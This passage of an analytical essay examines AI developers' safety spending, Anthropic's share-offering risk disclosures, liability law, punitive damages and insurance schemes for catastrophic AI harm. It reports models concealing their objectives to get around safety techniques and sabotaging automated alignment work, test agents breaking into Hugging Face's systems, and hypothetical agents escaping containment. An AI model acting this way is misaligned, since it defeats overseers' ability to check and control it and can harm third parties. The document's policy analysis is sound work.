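OpenAI still plans to automate research, but with later dates and a broader aim. *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) reports that in October 2025 Altman set a goal of building an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by 2028. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met the first goal, with a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It now expects the full researcher by March 2028, eight months after the 2023 plan's deadline for using such a system to solve alignment.

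OpenAI has not said how it will divide this system's labour between alignment and capability research. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its research staff were using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for each day of human work, and that the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day. It did not publish the share of its computing power going to safety research, although its figures for Astra show that it can track how its chips are used from week to week.

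OpenAI supports a legal duty for companies to report their progress towards AI that improves itself. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also wants companies' voluntary safety frameworks to become mandatory, with outside auditors and government agencies enforcing them. A duty to report progress in automation would show how fast companies were moving, but they would have to report their safety research separately to show how they were using that speed.

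Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research and development computing power between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Anthropic has disclosed more than OpenAI, but its estimate covers a single week and depends on its own judgement of what counts as safety work.

Comparing the 6% with OpenAI's 20% would be misleading, because Anthropic's figure is a share of current research and OpenAI's was a share of the computing power it had in 2023. You reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in the whole of 2023. If half of the 2026 sum went on research, 6% of that half would be about $300 million in three months. A small share of a fast-growing budget can therefore pay for more research than a large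 share of an old one, but safety research won't catch up with capability research if both grow equally fast.

In *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, Wheatley (2026) quotes Anthropic calling computing power "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give independent evaluators access to internal data comparable to its own risk assessors', so that the evaluators can monitor figures such as computing power.

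A review of Anthropic by METR, an independent evaluator, suggests how much the public would learn from such access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose this and to describe many of the redactions. An evaluator in this position can report whether a company kept a promise, but the public has to trust the evaluator's judgement.

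Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose more detailed reporting. A company would log all its computing work and publish a breakdown, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to verify. The breakdown would separate capability research, other research, serving customers, misuse checks and idle chips. Work that improves both safety and capabilities would count as capability research. In the example of the company with 100 units, this rule would stop it from relabelling product work, but the company would also get no credit for safety methods that happen to improve the product. The company would describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects it had placed outside capability research, so that readers could judge whether it had classified them correctly.

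Dean and Larsen think that companies could still evade the basic version of this system, and that extra measures could reduce the error to about 6%. An error of that size would matter little in verifying one of their examples, a cut in capability research from 66% of computing power to 20%. But if the 6% means percentage points of total computing power, it is larger than the 4% they assume for all other research in a company that has not slowed down. An auditor might then be able to confirm a large shift away from capability research but not a small safety budget.

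They also want companies to publish the breakdown where a false statement has consequences, whereas OpenAI made its 2023 promise on its website. They would start with the safety frameworks required by SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and later move the breakdown to financial disclosures or another channel with real liability.

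## Who would pay if safety plans failed: Anthropic's 2026 share-offering documents

Financial disclosures already carry this kind of liability. Any company that sells shares to the public must publish a prospectus, and investors can sue over false statements in it. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026 as part of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A prospectus is meant to show investors how they might lose money, but readers can also use this one, with the figures that followed in November, to estimate how much of a disaster's cost Anthropic could pay and how much would fall to everyone else.

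### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and acknowledged that people inside the company share this concern. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that it also described a risk in automated alignment. Claude, the company's AI model, does a growing share of its coding and research, including safety research. A misaligned model could undermine that work or introduce flaws into the training of later models. Anthropic added that it may become less able to measure how well its models are aligned, because they have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives.

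Zeballos-Roig, in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, quotes the company as saying that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage". Anthropic doubts that any single insurer, or perhaps even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophe, so buying more coverage might not be possible. Insurers may lack both the expertise and the capacity, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

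Anthropic has also given indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses, such as damages a customer has to pay after using Claude. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that some of these indemnities have no upper limit, and that insurance did not fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Courts have also not settled who is responsible when an AI agent acting for a user causes harm. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* describes the company's warning that the resulting claims could be large.

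Anthropic told investors that it might delay or withhold a model that needed more testing, and that this could weaken its competitive position. The company would bear that loss, while most of the benefit of holding back would go to people outside it.

These warnings are not forecasts, because companies list every serious risk they can think of. They do so partly because investors who knew about a risk will find it harder to sue over it later. Even so, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the company played down the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety to sound like a normal business. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the company wrote little about the risks to everyone else. The filing's legal purpose is to inform investors, so its warnings give Anthropic some protection from shareholder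 lawsuits without protecting the public from Anthropic.

### Who pays first and who pays last

Suppose an AI system causes a disaster and the courts order its developer to pay for all the harm. The developer's insurers pay first, up to their policy limits, and then the developer pays from its own money. If that is not enough, it can sell new shares, which makes the existing ones worth less. If nobody will buy them, the developer goes bankrupt, and the victims share what is left with its other creditors. The victims bear the rest of the loss unless taxpayers help them.

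Insurance could pay only a limited amount. Trout estimates that a company could buy at most about $20 billion of cover by combining several of the largest policies available. Existing policies probably cover most small AI accidents, but he thinks they almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI altogether, and *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes government measures to bring them back. American property and casualty insurers have a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion, which also has to support every other risk they cover.

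Anthropic's own money could cover much more. Mowshowitz calculates that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. It reported a loss of about $80 billion for the first half of 2026, but he explains that this came from revaluing notes that convert into shares, and that the company took in more cash than it spent. In November it offered 825 million shares at $83 each, according to Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*. Those shares total about $68.5 billion, but some belonged to existing owners, who keep the proceeds. Anthropic may therefore have up to $200 billion.

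Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic has also committed to spending $895.4 billion, mostly on computing power. About $70 billion of this is due within a year, and about $214 billion is conditional or comes with a right to cancel, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026).

Shareholders own whatever Anthropic is worth after its debts. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts that value at $1.4 trillion at $78 a share, counting shares the company has promised but not yet issued. At $83 a share, it is about $1.5 trillion. Both figures include the company's cash. Most of the rest is what investors will pay for future profits, and it could disappear in a day.

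The following table uses an invented company with similar finances. It has $20 billion of insurance that pays in full, $200 billion in cash and a total value of $1.5 trillion. The third column assumes that investors still believe in the business after the disaster, and the fourth assumes that they don't, so only the cash is left.

| Harm to others | Paid by insurers | Paid by the company if the business keeps its value | Paid by the company if only its cash is left | Left to victims and taxpayers |
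|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $10 billion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $500 billion | $20 billion | $480 billion (96%) | $200 billion (40%) | 0 to $280 billion |
| $10 trillion | $20 billion | $1.5 trillion (15%) | $200 billion (2%) | $8.5 to $9.8 trillion |

The company pays nothing if its insurers cover the $10 billion, and all of it if they successfully refuse. It could afford the full amount, which is only 5% of its cash.

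If damages reached $500 billion, whether victims were paid in full would depend on what investors thought of the company afterwards. If customers stayed, the company could sell shares to raise the $280 billion it lacked. If customers left or the government shut down its models, it would pay at most 40% of the damages, and only about a quarter if suppliers had already collected the $70 billion due to them that year.

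If the harm came to $10 trillion, the company would pay at most 15% of it, even if investors valued the company as highly after the disaster as before. In the worked example, deploying with no safety work became cheaper for the developer than working now once its share fell below 15%. The company's share could be lower if some victims couldn't prove that its AI had harmed them. If courts upheld only half of the claims by value, the company would still pay up to $1.5 trillion towards a harm of $10 trillion, but its share of a $500 billion harm would fall from 96% to 46%.

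### Why a company ignores losses it cannot pay

Someone who buys ten Anthropic shares at $83 can lose at most $830, whatever the company does. This rule, limited liability, lets people invest in companies they have no time to supervise. It also prevents courts from taking shareholders' houses to pay the company's victims. The New England bank presidents had less of this protection, and they took more risks once the law shielded more of their household wealth.

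In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell analysed how limited assets weaken the incentive to take precautions. A company can lose no more than its assets, however much harm it causes, so it chooses its precautions as if the harm could never exceed them. Suppose a safety measure costs $50 billion and reduces the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by one percentage point. It prevents $100 billion of expected harm, but reduces the expected losses of a company worth $1.5 trillion by only $15 billion. The company will not pay for it, although society would get back twice the cost. Such a company also has little reason to insure itself against the largest losses, because the premiums would pay for harm that its victims would otherwise bear.

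Trout notes a complication raised by the economist Randolph Beard. Precautions cost a company less than they seem to, because if it goes bankrupt, its victims cannot collect the money it has already spent. With a 1% chance of bankruptcy, a $50 billion measure effectively costs $49.5 billion. This discount is too small to matter for rare disasters. Trout also cites strong evidence from environmental law that companies with too few assets do take less care.

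The table shows what victims receive, which can be much less than what shareholders lose. In the $500 billion disaster that ruins the business, victims receive $220 billion from the company and its insurers, but shareholders lose the full $1.5 trillion, so they have a strong reason to want it prevented. The risk of ruin can therefore protect the public well against harms smaller than the company's value. Above that value, the incentive stops growing, because shareholders lose the same amount whether the harm is $2 trillion or $10 trillion.

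Trout asked whether frontier developers could survive a $20 billion judgment. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions, but many start-ups plausibly could not. He thought Anthropic might survive only by persuading investors to put in more money. His figures dated from mid-2025 or earlier, when Anthropic had annualised revenue of about $2 billion and was valued at about $60 billion.

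By Trout's test, Anthropic now belongs with the large firms. Its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and $20 billion is about 15% of the cash it held before the share offering. His doubts probably still apply to much smaller developers such as Cohere, whose annualised revenue was about $100 million. OpenAI is harder to classify because its filing for a share offering is confidential.

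Anthropic's value has risen about 25-fold since Trout's figures, so its owners have that much more to lose. Whether this makes the public safer depends on how much harm the company's systems could do. If the worst plausible disaster has become more than 25 times as large, Anthropic could cover a smaller share of the damage than before. Nobody has good figures for how much the potential harm has grown, but the company itself warns about systems that are becoming more capable and more autonomous.

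To his surprise, Trout concluded that inability to pay was not the main problem in this industry. He expects that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would act much the same if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in reserve. He thinks the race for customers and founders' overconfidence matter more. This is a good reason not to explain too much by the share of losses a company would bear, since people who believe that the winner will decide humanity's future may care little about a fine. But $80 billion is small compared with the losses at the bottom of the table, and Trout did not test what founders would do if they were liable for trillions.

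### The objection that developers would die too

If AI kills everyone, it will kill the founders of AI companies along with their children and friends. Neither limited liability nor insurance can protect them from that. Passengers trust a pilot partly because the pilot is on the plane too, and AI developers share the risk in the same way. They also know more about the danger than most people do. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. A founder who is rich, fairly young and has a family has at least as much to lose as anyone alive. On this view, a founder who carries on must believe that the benefits justify the risk, or that someone more careless would otherwise build the technology first. Either belief could be mistaken, but a founder who acts on it is not leaving the loss to others.

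The danger influences some people in the industry. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned in September, warning that the leading companies were "gambling with our lives".

Anthropic's seven founders would bear the full loss of their own lives, as the objection holds, but their deaths would be only about a billionth of the total if everyone died. Whether fear for their own lives makes them careful enough depends on what they would gain by taking the risk.

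Suppose that delaying a new system would reduce the risk of extinction by one in 10,000 and cost the company 1% of its value, or $15 billion. A founder who owns 1% of the company would lose $150 million. If the founder considers only their own life and those of nine relatives, and values each at $1 billion, the reduction in risk is worth $1 million to them, so they refuse the delay. The other eight billion people face the same risk of dying. Even if they value their lives at only $1 million each, the delay is worth $800 billion to them, far more than it would cost the company.

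Pilots are trustworthy because they gain very little from a dangerous landing, so they want to take about the same risks as their passengers. Passengers would trust a pilot less if the pilot earned $150 million for arriving on time.

The objection is much stronger when a delay would greatly reduce the risk. If the reduction were more than 1.5 percentage points, the founder in the example would choose to delay for selfish reasons alone. Someone who accepts Amodei's figures and thinks a delay would remove a good part of the risk therefore has a strong personal reason to wait. Competition weakens that reason, because a founder who expects a rival to build the same system anyway will not expect to save any lives by stopping. Fear of death also does little to deter founders from risking smaller disasters, since most catastrophes that cost $10 trillion would leave them alive.

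Other people would also gain from advanced AI. If it would cure their diseases, a delay could cost them far more than $15 billion, and a founder might even be too cautious from their point of view. A founder who considers only personal gains and losses ignores the lives AI might save, but also those it might end. The financial gains are easier to trace, and go to shareholders. These include Amazon and Google, which each hold stakes in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion and supply its computing power.

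### Where moral hazard ends and externality begins

In the strict sense, moral hazard requires someone else to bear a loss that would otherwise fall on the developer. An insurer does this when it pays for a $10 billion accident. The victims of a bankrupt company also do this, because the company legally owed them for the loss and they bear whatever it cannot pay.

Anthropic's indemnities, by contrast, raise its own share of the losses, which should make it more careful, but they give customers less reason to check what Claude is doing. They also don't protect people who aren't customers, and if Anthropic went bankrupt, customers claiming under an indemnity would compete with the injured for the same money.

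An expected government rescue would also create moral hazard in the strict sense, which Trout calls "charity hazard". Such a rescue resembles the deposit guarantee that kept insolvent thrifts open, except that the company pays no premium for it. One reason to expect a rescue is that suppliers are counting on hundreds of billions of dollars from Anthropic and would have good cause to lobby for one. But when Anthropic published its prospectus, it was in court with the US government over the Department of War's decision to designate it a security risk. The moral hazard would also depend on the form of the rescue. If shareholders expected the government to keep Claude running but let them lose everything, the rescue would give them little reason to be careless.

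Extinction does not fit the definition of moral hazard, because the developer does not pass a loss to anyone else. The loss would fall directly on eight billion people, which makes it an externality. A larger insurance policy or cash reserve would not change a developer's incentives around extinction, because the developer would never have to pay. Trout agrees that nobody can insure against extinction commercially, but he expects preventing lesser catastrophes to reduce the risk of extinction too, to the extent that they have the same causes.

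### Who controls Anthropic and what they would lose

Anthropic's losses affect its decisions only through the people who make those decisions. In most companies, people who own more shares have more votes, but Anthropic has largely separated share ownership from voting power.

Anthropic's seven founders jointly hold a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. The share has no economic rights, so their wealth depends on the ordinary shares they also own. Public shareholders could lose more than a trillion dollars in a disaster but could not outvote the founders. The founders can therefore hold back a dangerous model when investors are impatient for revenue, or release one when investors are nervous.

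The founders have publicly pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Giving away their ordinary shares would not in itself cost them this vote, which comes from the special share. If the founders cared only about money, the pledge would not change whether a risky release was attractive to them, because it reduces a founder's gain from a successful release and loss from a failed one by the same proportion.

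The pledge does make a difference when a founder weighs money against something else. In the earlier example, the delay would cost the founder $30 million instead of $150 million. That is still too much for a one-in-10,000 reduction in the risk of extinction, but the founder would now accept the delay if it reduced the risk by more than 0.3 percentage points, instead of 1.5. The pledge also gives a founder who cares about other people's lives less financial reason to oppose the delay. The effect is weaker if the founder is eager for the charities to be well funded, because they too will receive more if the share price rises.

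The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created to keep the company to its mission, elects a majority of the board. The trust's shares have no economic rights, and Anthropic describes the trustees as financially disinterested. They neither earn money from a fast release nor lose money if it goes wrong. As with the donors who fund safety research, the amount they stand to lose is a poor guide to how careful they will be.

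The trustees can appoint directors who are willing to stop a release. But Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he sees as serving good corporate governance more than AI safety. Employees are likely to own shares, so the people who could overrule the trustees have the financial interest that the trustees lack.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects, and against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. This allows them to hold back a model at the shareholders' expense. But the public can't force them to, because under Delaware law only shareholders with a minimum holding can sue to enforce this balancing requirement. Everyone else could only sue for damages after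 a disaster had happened.

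## Proposals to make AI developers liable and insured

A developer may decide to wait for better safety tools years before anyone can sue over a disaster. The prospect of a lawsuit can still influence that decision if the company expects to lose and to have the money to pay. Several proposals would change who is liable, how much they owe, or whether they must carry insurance. The timing of these costs matters as much as their size, because a cost that a developer notices only after the promised tool has failed to arrive can't lead it to start its safety work earlier.

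### Developer or user

The Trump administration would rather rely on existing liability law than write new rules for AI. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks favour this approach. On 9 October the administration's new AI task force told companies to disclose incidents immediately and "remedy any and all harm", but did not say what would happen if they didn't.

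As Anthropic warned its investors, existing law leaves open who pays when AI causes harm. A developer trains the model, but the business that uses it chooses the task and gives the instructions. Courts also haven't settled how careful a developer has to be. For now, contracts shift much of the cost to customers. Allen quotes OpenAI's standard business terms, which limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. The usual exception is for intellectual property claims, which the large developers promise to cover.

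Several bills would clarify developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, as the Senate Judiciary Committee summarises it, would apply product liability law to AI, letting people sue developers over a defective design or a failure to warn. A model state bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on AI risk, is stricter. Victims of a catastrophe would have to show that a frontier model caused the harm, but not that the developer had been careless or that no human was in control. The bill would also void contracts that force others to cover the developer's losses.

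The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage. If Congress passed the draft in January 2027, those measures would begin in mid-2028, a few months after OpenAI expects to have its full automated researcher. A company expecting the law would have some reason to prepare, but it could also rush to deploy before the law took effect.

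For everyday accidents, it may not matter much whether the law names the developer or the customer. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one AI provider and several competing businesses that use its model. The provider chooses how much safety training to do and negotiates a fee with each business. The businesses then add safety training of their own and compete for customers. Each business's cost per unit of output is

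*a* + *b*/*n*^β,

where *n* is the effective amount of safety data, *b*/*n*^β is the part of the cost that more safety data can remove, and β measures how quickly training reduces it. If β is 0.5, halving this part takes four times as much data.

Competition generally leads the businesses to invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's profits. The provider may invest too little, because its fees do not capture the full benefit of its safety work. Tsoy assumes the provider is not liable for accidents, but reports similar results if it is, probably because the two sides bargain over the fee and can shift the cost between them. In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum level of safety does raise investment, though a strict one reduces profits and might drive the provider out of the market.

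Tsoy leaves out catastrophes, and the result probably would not apply to them. The victims of a catastrophe take no part in negotiating the fee, so nobody negotiating it represents their losses unless the law makes the developer or its customers pay for them.

### Damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has the most developed plan for making developers take account of losses they could never pay. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large for anyone to compensate. He would have courts make developers pay for that risk earlier, when a smaller accident reveals the same danger. The accident's victim would receive punitive damages, a sum on top of compensation, to reflect the catastrophe the developer had risked.

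Weil also wants strict liability for frontier AI. His *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, activities for which the law makes people pay for the harm they cause even if they took reasonable care.

His formula for punitive damages appears in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages to Mitigate Catastrophic AI Risk*:

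*S* = *N* × (*CP*/*CT*) × (*EP*/*EA*).

*S* is the award to one plaintiff. *N* is the expected harm from the developer's conduct that is too large to compensate. *CP* is the plaintiff's loss, and *CT* is the total compensable harm the conduct could be expected to cause. *EP* measures how much precautions against the plaintiff's kind of accident also reduce the catastrophic risk. It is 1 if precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected loss also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0 if they leave that risk unchanged. *EA* is the average of this measure over all the compensable harm.

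Suppose a developer releases a system with a one-in-10,000 chance of causing $100 trillion of harm. If none of that harm could be compensated, *N* is $10 billion. The system is also expected to cause $500 million of ordinary harm. Half of that comes from bad advice, which is unrelated to the catastrophic risk, and half from AI agents escaping their restrictions, which is closely related to it, so *EA* is 0.5.

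An escaped agent then shuts down a hospital's computers, at a cost of $50 million. The hospital receives that sum as compensation and, in punitive damages,

$10 billion × (50/500) × (1/0.5) = $2 billion.

A hospital that lost $50 million because of bad advice would receive compensation but no punitive damages. The developer's expected punitive damages across all accidents total $10 billion, which equals the expected harm it would otherwise have left to other people.

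The developer can estimate its expected liability before it releases anything. Suppose $1 billion of extra containment would halve the risk from escaping agents, including the risk of catastrophe. Under ordinary damages, the containment would save the developer only $125 million on average, so the developer would not buy it. Under Weil's formula, it would save about $5.1 billion. Near misses may also happen well before the promised tool is due, so a developer could owe large damages for its present methods while it waits.

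A developer might prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk. The formula partly guards against this. If the developer halves the number of escapes but leaves the catastrophic risk unchanged, each dollar of compensation for an escape carries $80 of punitive damages instead of $40, and the expected total is still $10 billion. But if the developer eliminates every small accident, nobody sues and it pays nothing. Weil acknowledges this problem in the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and says it is why the award should depend heavily on how closely the accident is tied to the catastrophic risk.

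The calculation also needs numbers that nobody has. Juries often estimate a plaintiff's losses, but they have no experience of estimating the chance of a $100 trillion disaster. Two experts' estimates could easily differ by a factor of 100, and the award would differ by the same factor. The US Supreme Court also said in 2003 that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation are constitutional, and the hospital's award is 40 times its loss.

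Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argue that liability should mostly fill gaps until the government regulates AI properly. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability addresses the core problem directly. He is right about the incentive in the worked example, since the developer would do the safety work voluntarily if it bore enough of the harm. It is harder to say whether courts could make it bear that much.

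### Where lawsuits fall short

Victims first have to prove what happened. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Allen reports that Hugging Face had little leverage because it had no contract with OpenAI. Hugging Face asked for a full log of what the agents had done, but OpenAI had not agreed to provide one by early September. A court can order a company to hand over records, but only after someone has sued. Many victims of an AI accident would not know which company's model had harmed them.

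The break-in is close to the kind of near miss Weil has in mind. It caused no substantial harm, so ordinary compensation would be small. But Weil points out in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) that the gravest scenarios would happen through weakened safeguards and breached containment.

Lawsuits are also slow. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) argues that most cases end in settlements drafted by lawyers, without an expert investigation of what went wrong. Delay has little effect on what a company expects to pay, since at a discount rate of 5%, a dollar due in five years costs it 78 cents today. Delay affects managers more, because they may have sold their shares and left by then. It also keeps other developers from learning how to prevent the next accident.

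Even under Weil's formula, a developer cannot pay more in damages than it owns. If the chance of the $100 trillion disaster were 5% instead of one in 10,000, *N* would be $5 trillion, more than three times Anthropic's value at its offering price. Plaintiffs could not collect that much through any series of near-miss awards. The formula works best for a disaster that is very unlikely and has frequent small precursors. Someone who accepts Amodei's estimate that AI has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity cannot rely on the formula.

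Weil himself names two more gaps in a post for the Institute for Law & AI. Some catastrophic risks may give no warning, so there would be no near miss to punish. A company that advances the frontier may also cause its rivals to hurry and take less care, but making it pay for their accidents would be neither fair nor practical. Competitive pressure is one of the main reasons a developer might deploy without the promised tool, and making developers liable for their own accidents does little to reduce it.

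### How an insurer could make a developer more careful

Compulsory insurance would make more money available to pay court judgments, and the insurer would charge for the risk before anything went wrong. But a developer whose insurer pays for its accidents has less to lose by being careless. Trout's study of insurers and AI developers, cited in earlier sections, offers a framework for working out which effect is larger.

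In Trout's account, a company without insurance is often not careful enough, because it cannot pay for the worst losses, is racing rivals for customers, or has overconfident founders. Insurance makes it less careful still, and a higher policy limit can strengthen this effect. To offset this, insurers can make the company pay part of each loss, base its premium on its own risk, inspect it, require particular precautions, and refuse claims after gross negligence. Some also pay for safety research or lobby for stricter rules. If these measures raise the company's care by more than the cover reduced it, insurance has what Trout calls a "net regulatory effect".

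In the worked example, the premium depends heavily on what the insurer can enforce. Suppose the law requires the developer to insure all of the harm before it starts waiting for a tool that has an 80% chance of arriving. The insurer can expect to pay out 116 if the developer would deploy without the tool, but 36 if it would hold back. An insurer that can enforce a promise to hold back can therefore charge 80 less. Keeping the promise costs the developer only 42 on average, so it is willing to commit before anyone knows whether the tool will arrive.

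An insurer that cannot enforce the promise has to charge 116 whether or not the developer keeps it. Once the developer has paid the premium, it has no financial reason to hold back, because it no longer bears even 5% of the harm. Compulsory insurance without enforcement would therefore improve compensation for the public without making people safer.

An insurance premium can also restrain a developer that sincerely underestimates its risk, which liability alone would not do. The optimistic developer in the example bore every loss but still deployed without the tool, because it put the chance of failure below 31% when the true chance was 50%. An insurer with an accurate estimate would charge 500 to cover that deployment, but only 100 if the developer held back and did the safety work. Holding back costs 210 plus the premium, or 310 in total. That is less than 500, so the developer holds back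 whatever it believes about its own system. The decision now depends on the insurer's forecast, and the insurer loses money if that forecast is too optimistic.

Weil uses the same reasoning to argue against a rival plan, in which private organisations would certify developers. A version of the FRONTIER Act introduced in the House in July 2026 would require the largest developers to hire government-licensed auditors. Weil objects that developers would choose and pay these auditors, much as banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage investments before 2008. An auditor that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. An insurer can hire the same experts, but it has to pay claims if it misjudges the risk. Weil notes that Underwriters Laboratories, the private body that tests electrical products, began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who paid when buildings burned.

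Under Weil's plan, a policy would cover the whole company for a year, and a large change, such as a new frontier training run, would trigger a reassessment. An insurer could therefore examine a developer's plan for automated alignment before the developer built the system the plan was meant to make safe. The insurer could ask what the developer would do if automated alignment arrived late, and charge more if the developer had no good answer.

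The insurer would still need a reliable safety assessment. If automated researchers wrongly cleared a dangerous system, as Bowkis and colleagues fear they might, an insurer that relied on that assessment would set the premium too low. The insurer would have a stronger reason than the developer to look for the mistake, but no special ability to find it.

### A narrow mandate and a mutual insurer

Trout expects ordinary insurance to have little effect on small accidents that harm a developer's own customers, because those customers can already complain or leave. Insurers could do more about catastrophic accidents that would harm strangers, who have no such power over the developer, and whose likelihood people are worst at judging. But competing insurers may underprice these risks to win business, or save money on inspections.

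He therefore wants the law to require cover only for catastrophic losses that policies normally exclude, with high limits and a restricted choice of insurer. A single specialised insurer would cover the few leading developers, who would ideally own it together as a mutual. He prefers this to a broad requirement with low limits that any insurer could satisfy. He would also forbid developers to meet the requirement with a captive, an insurer owned by the one company it covers. Allen reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both explored captives, and describes a captive as a "balance sheet partition", because the money already belonged to the company.

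Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), whose market such rules would enlarge. According to a note to Trout (2026), *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, he finished the research before joining, and the company did not pay for it. His interest still matters because Trout, Dattani and Kvist have since argued together for a mutual, so the September 2026 proposal is not independent support for his conclusions.

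That proposal describes a mutual that would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents, and pool money for safety research. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by the same three writers (Trout, Dattani and Kvist), cites as a precedent the fire insurance mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752. The city's houses were wooden and closely packed, and the mutual spread methods of preventing fires and encouraged people to build in brick.

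Under a related proposal, shared residual liability, other developers would pay for part of the harm when one of them causes a disaster. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2025), this would give victims more money to draw on and give companies a reason to watch their rivals and cooperate with them on safety.

How developers divide the cost of a disaster matters a great deal. Suppose five developers are each worth $1.5 trillion, and one causes a $5 trillion disaster.

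| Arrangement | Paid by the company responsible | Paid by each of the other four | Left to victims and taxpayers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each company pays for its own disasters | $1.5 trillion | 0 | $3.5 trillion |
| All five pay equal shares | $1 trillion | $1 trillion | 0 |
| The company responsible pays all it can, and the others pay the rest | $1.5 trillion | $875 billion | 0 |

If all members pay equal shares, the victims are compensated in full, but the company responsible pays $500 billion less than it would have alone, which creates moral hazard within the pool. Making that company pay first preserves its incentive to prevent harm and gives the other four a reason to intervene early. They would want to know if a member was waiting for a safety tool but had no plan to delay deployment until the tool was ready, since they would share the cost of any resulting harm.

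The table's figures hold only if the companies keep their value after the disaster, and investors might well decide that all AI companies were now worth less. If each lost half its value, the five together could pay only $3.75 trillion. Members might also be reluctant to police each other, as Ohio's private insurance fund was reluctant to restrain Home State Savings Bank. The developers in a mutual would know the technology well, but each might go easy on the others in the hope of being treated the same way later.

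### The nuclear precedent

American nuclear power already has a pool like this. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, after private insurers made clear they would not fully insure reactors at a price the operators could afford. Today each plant carries about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all US reactors pay towards it, up to a limit of roughly $160 million per reactor. Together these come to about $16 billion. The operators' liability ends there, and Congress would have to decide how to handle any further losses.

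Reddy, writing on a personal blog, credits the system with making safety an everyday financial matter. Premiums rewarded improvements continuously and adapted faster than regulations, and shared liability gave operators a reason to coordinate. Reddy also lists conditions that AI does not meet: reactor designs changed slowly, physics limited the ways they could fail, and insurers had earlier accidents to learn from.

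In theory, the cap should make operators less careful about the worst accidents, because a loss of $100 billion costs them no more than a loss of $16 billion. Sharing the bill further weakens the incentive to be careful, because with roughly a hundred reactors in the pool, the operator of the one that failed pays only about 1% of the shared layer. But that operator also loses its reactor, which may be worth billions.

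It is hard to tell whether the cap has made operators less careful. Every American reactor has had limited liability, so there are no uncapped reactors to serve as a comparison group, as mutual thrifts did for stock thrifts. A federal agency has also licensed and inspected every reactor, so a good safety record could mean either that the cap did no harm or that inspectors made up for the harm it did.

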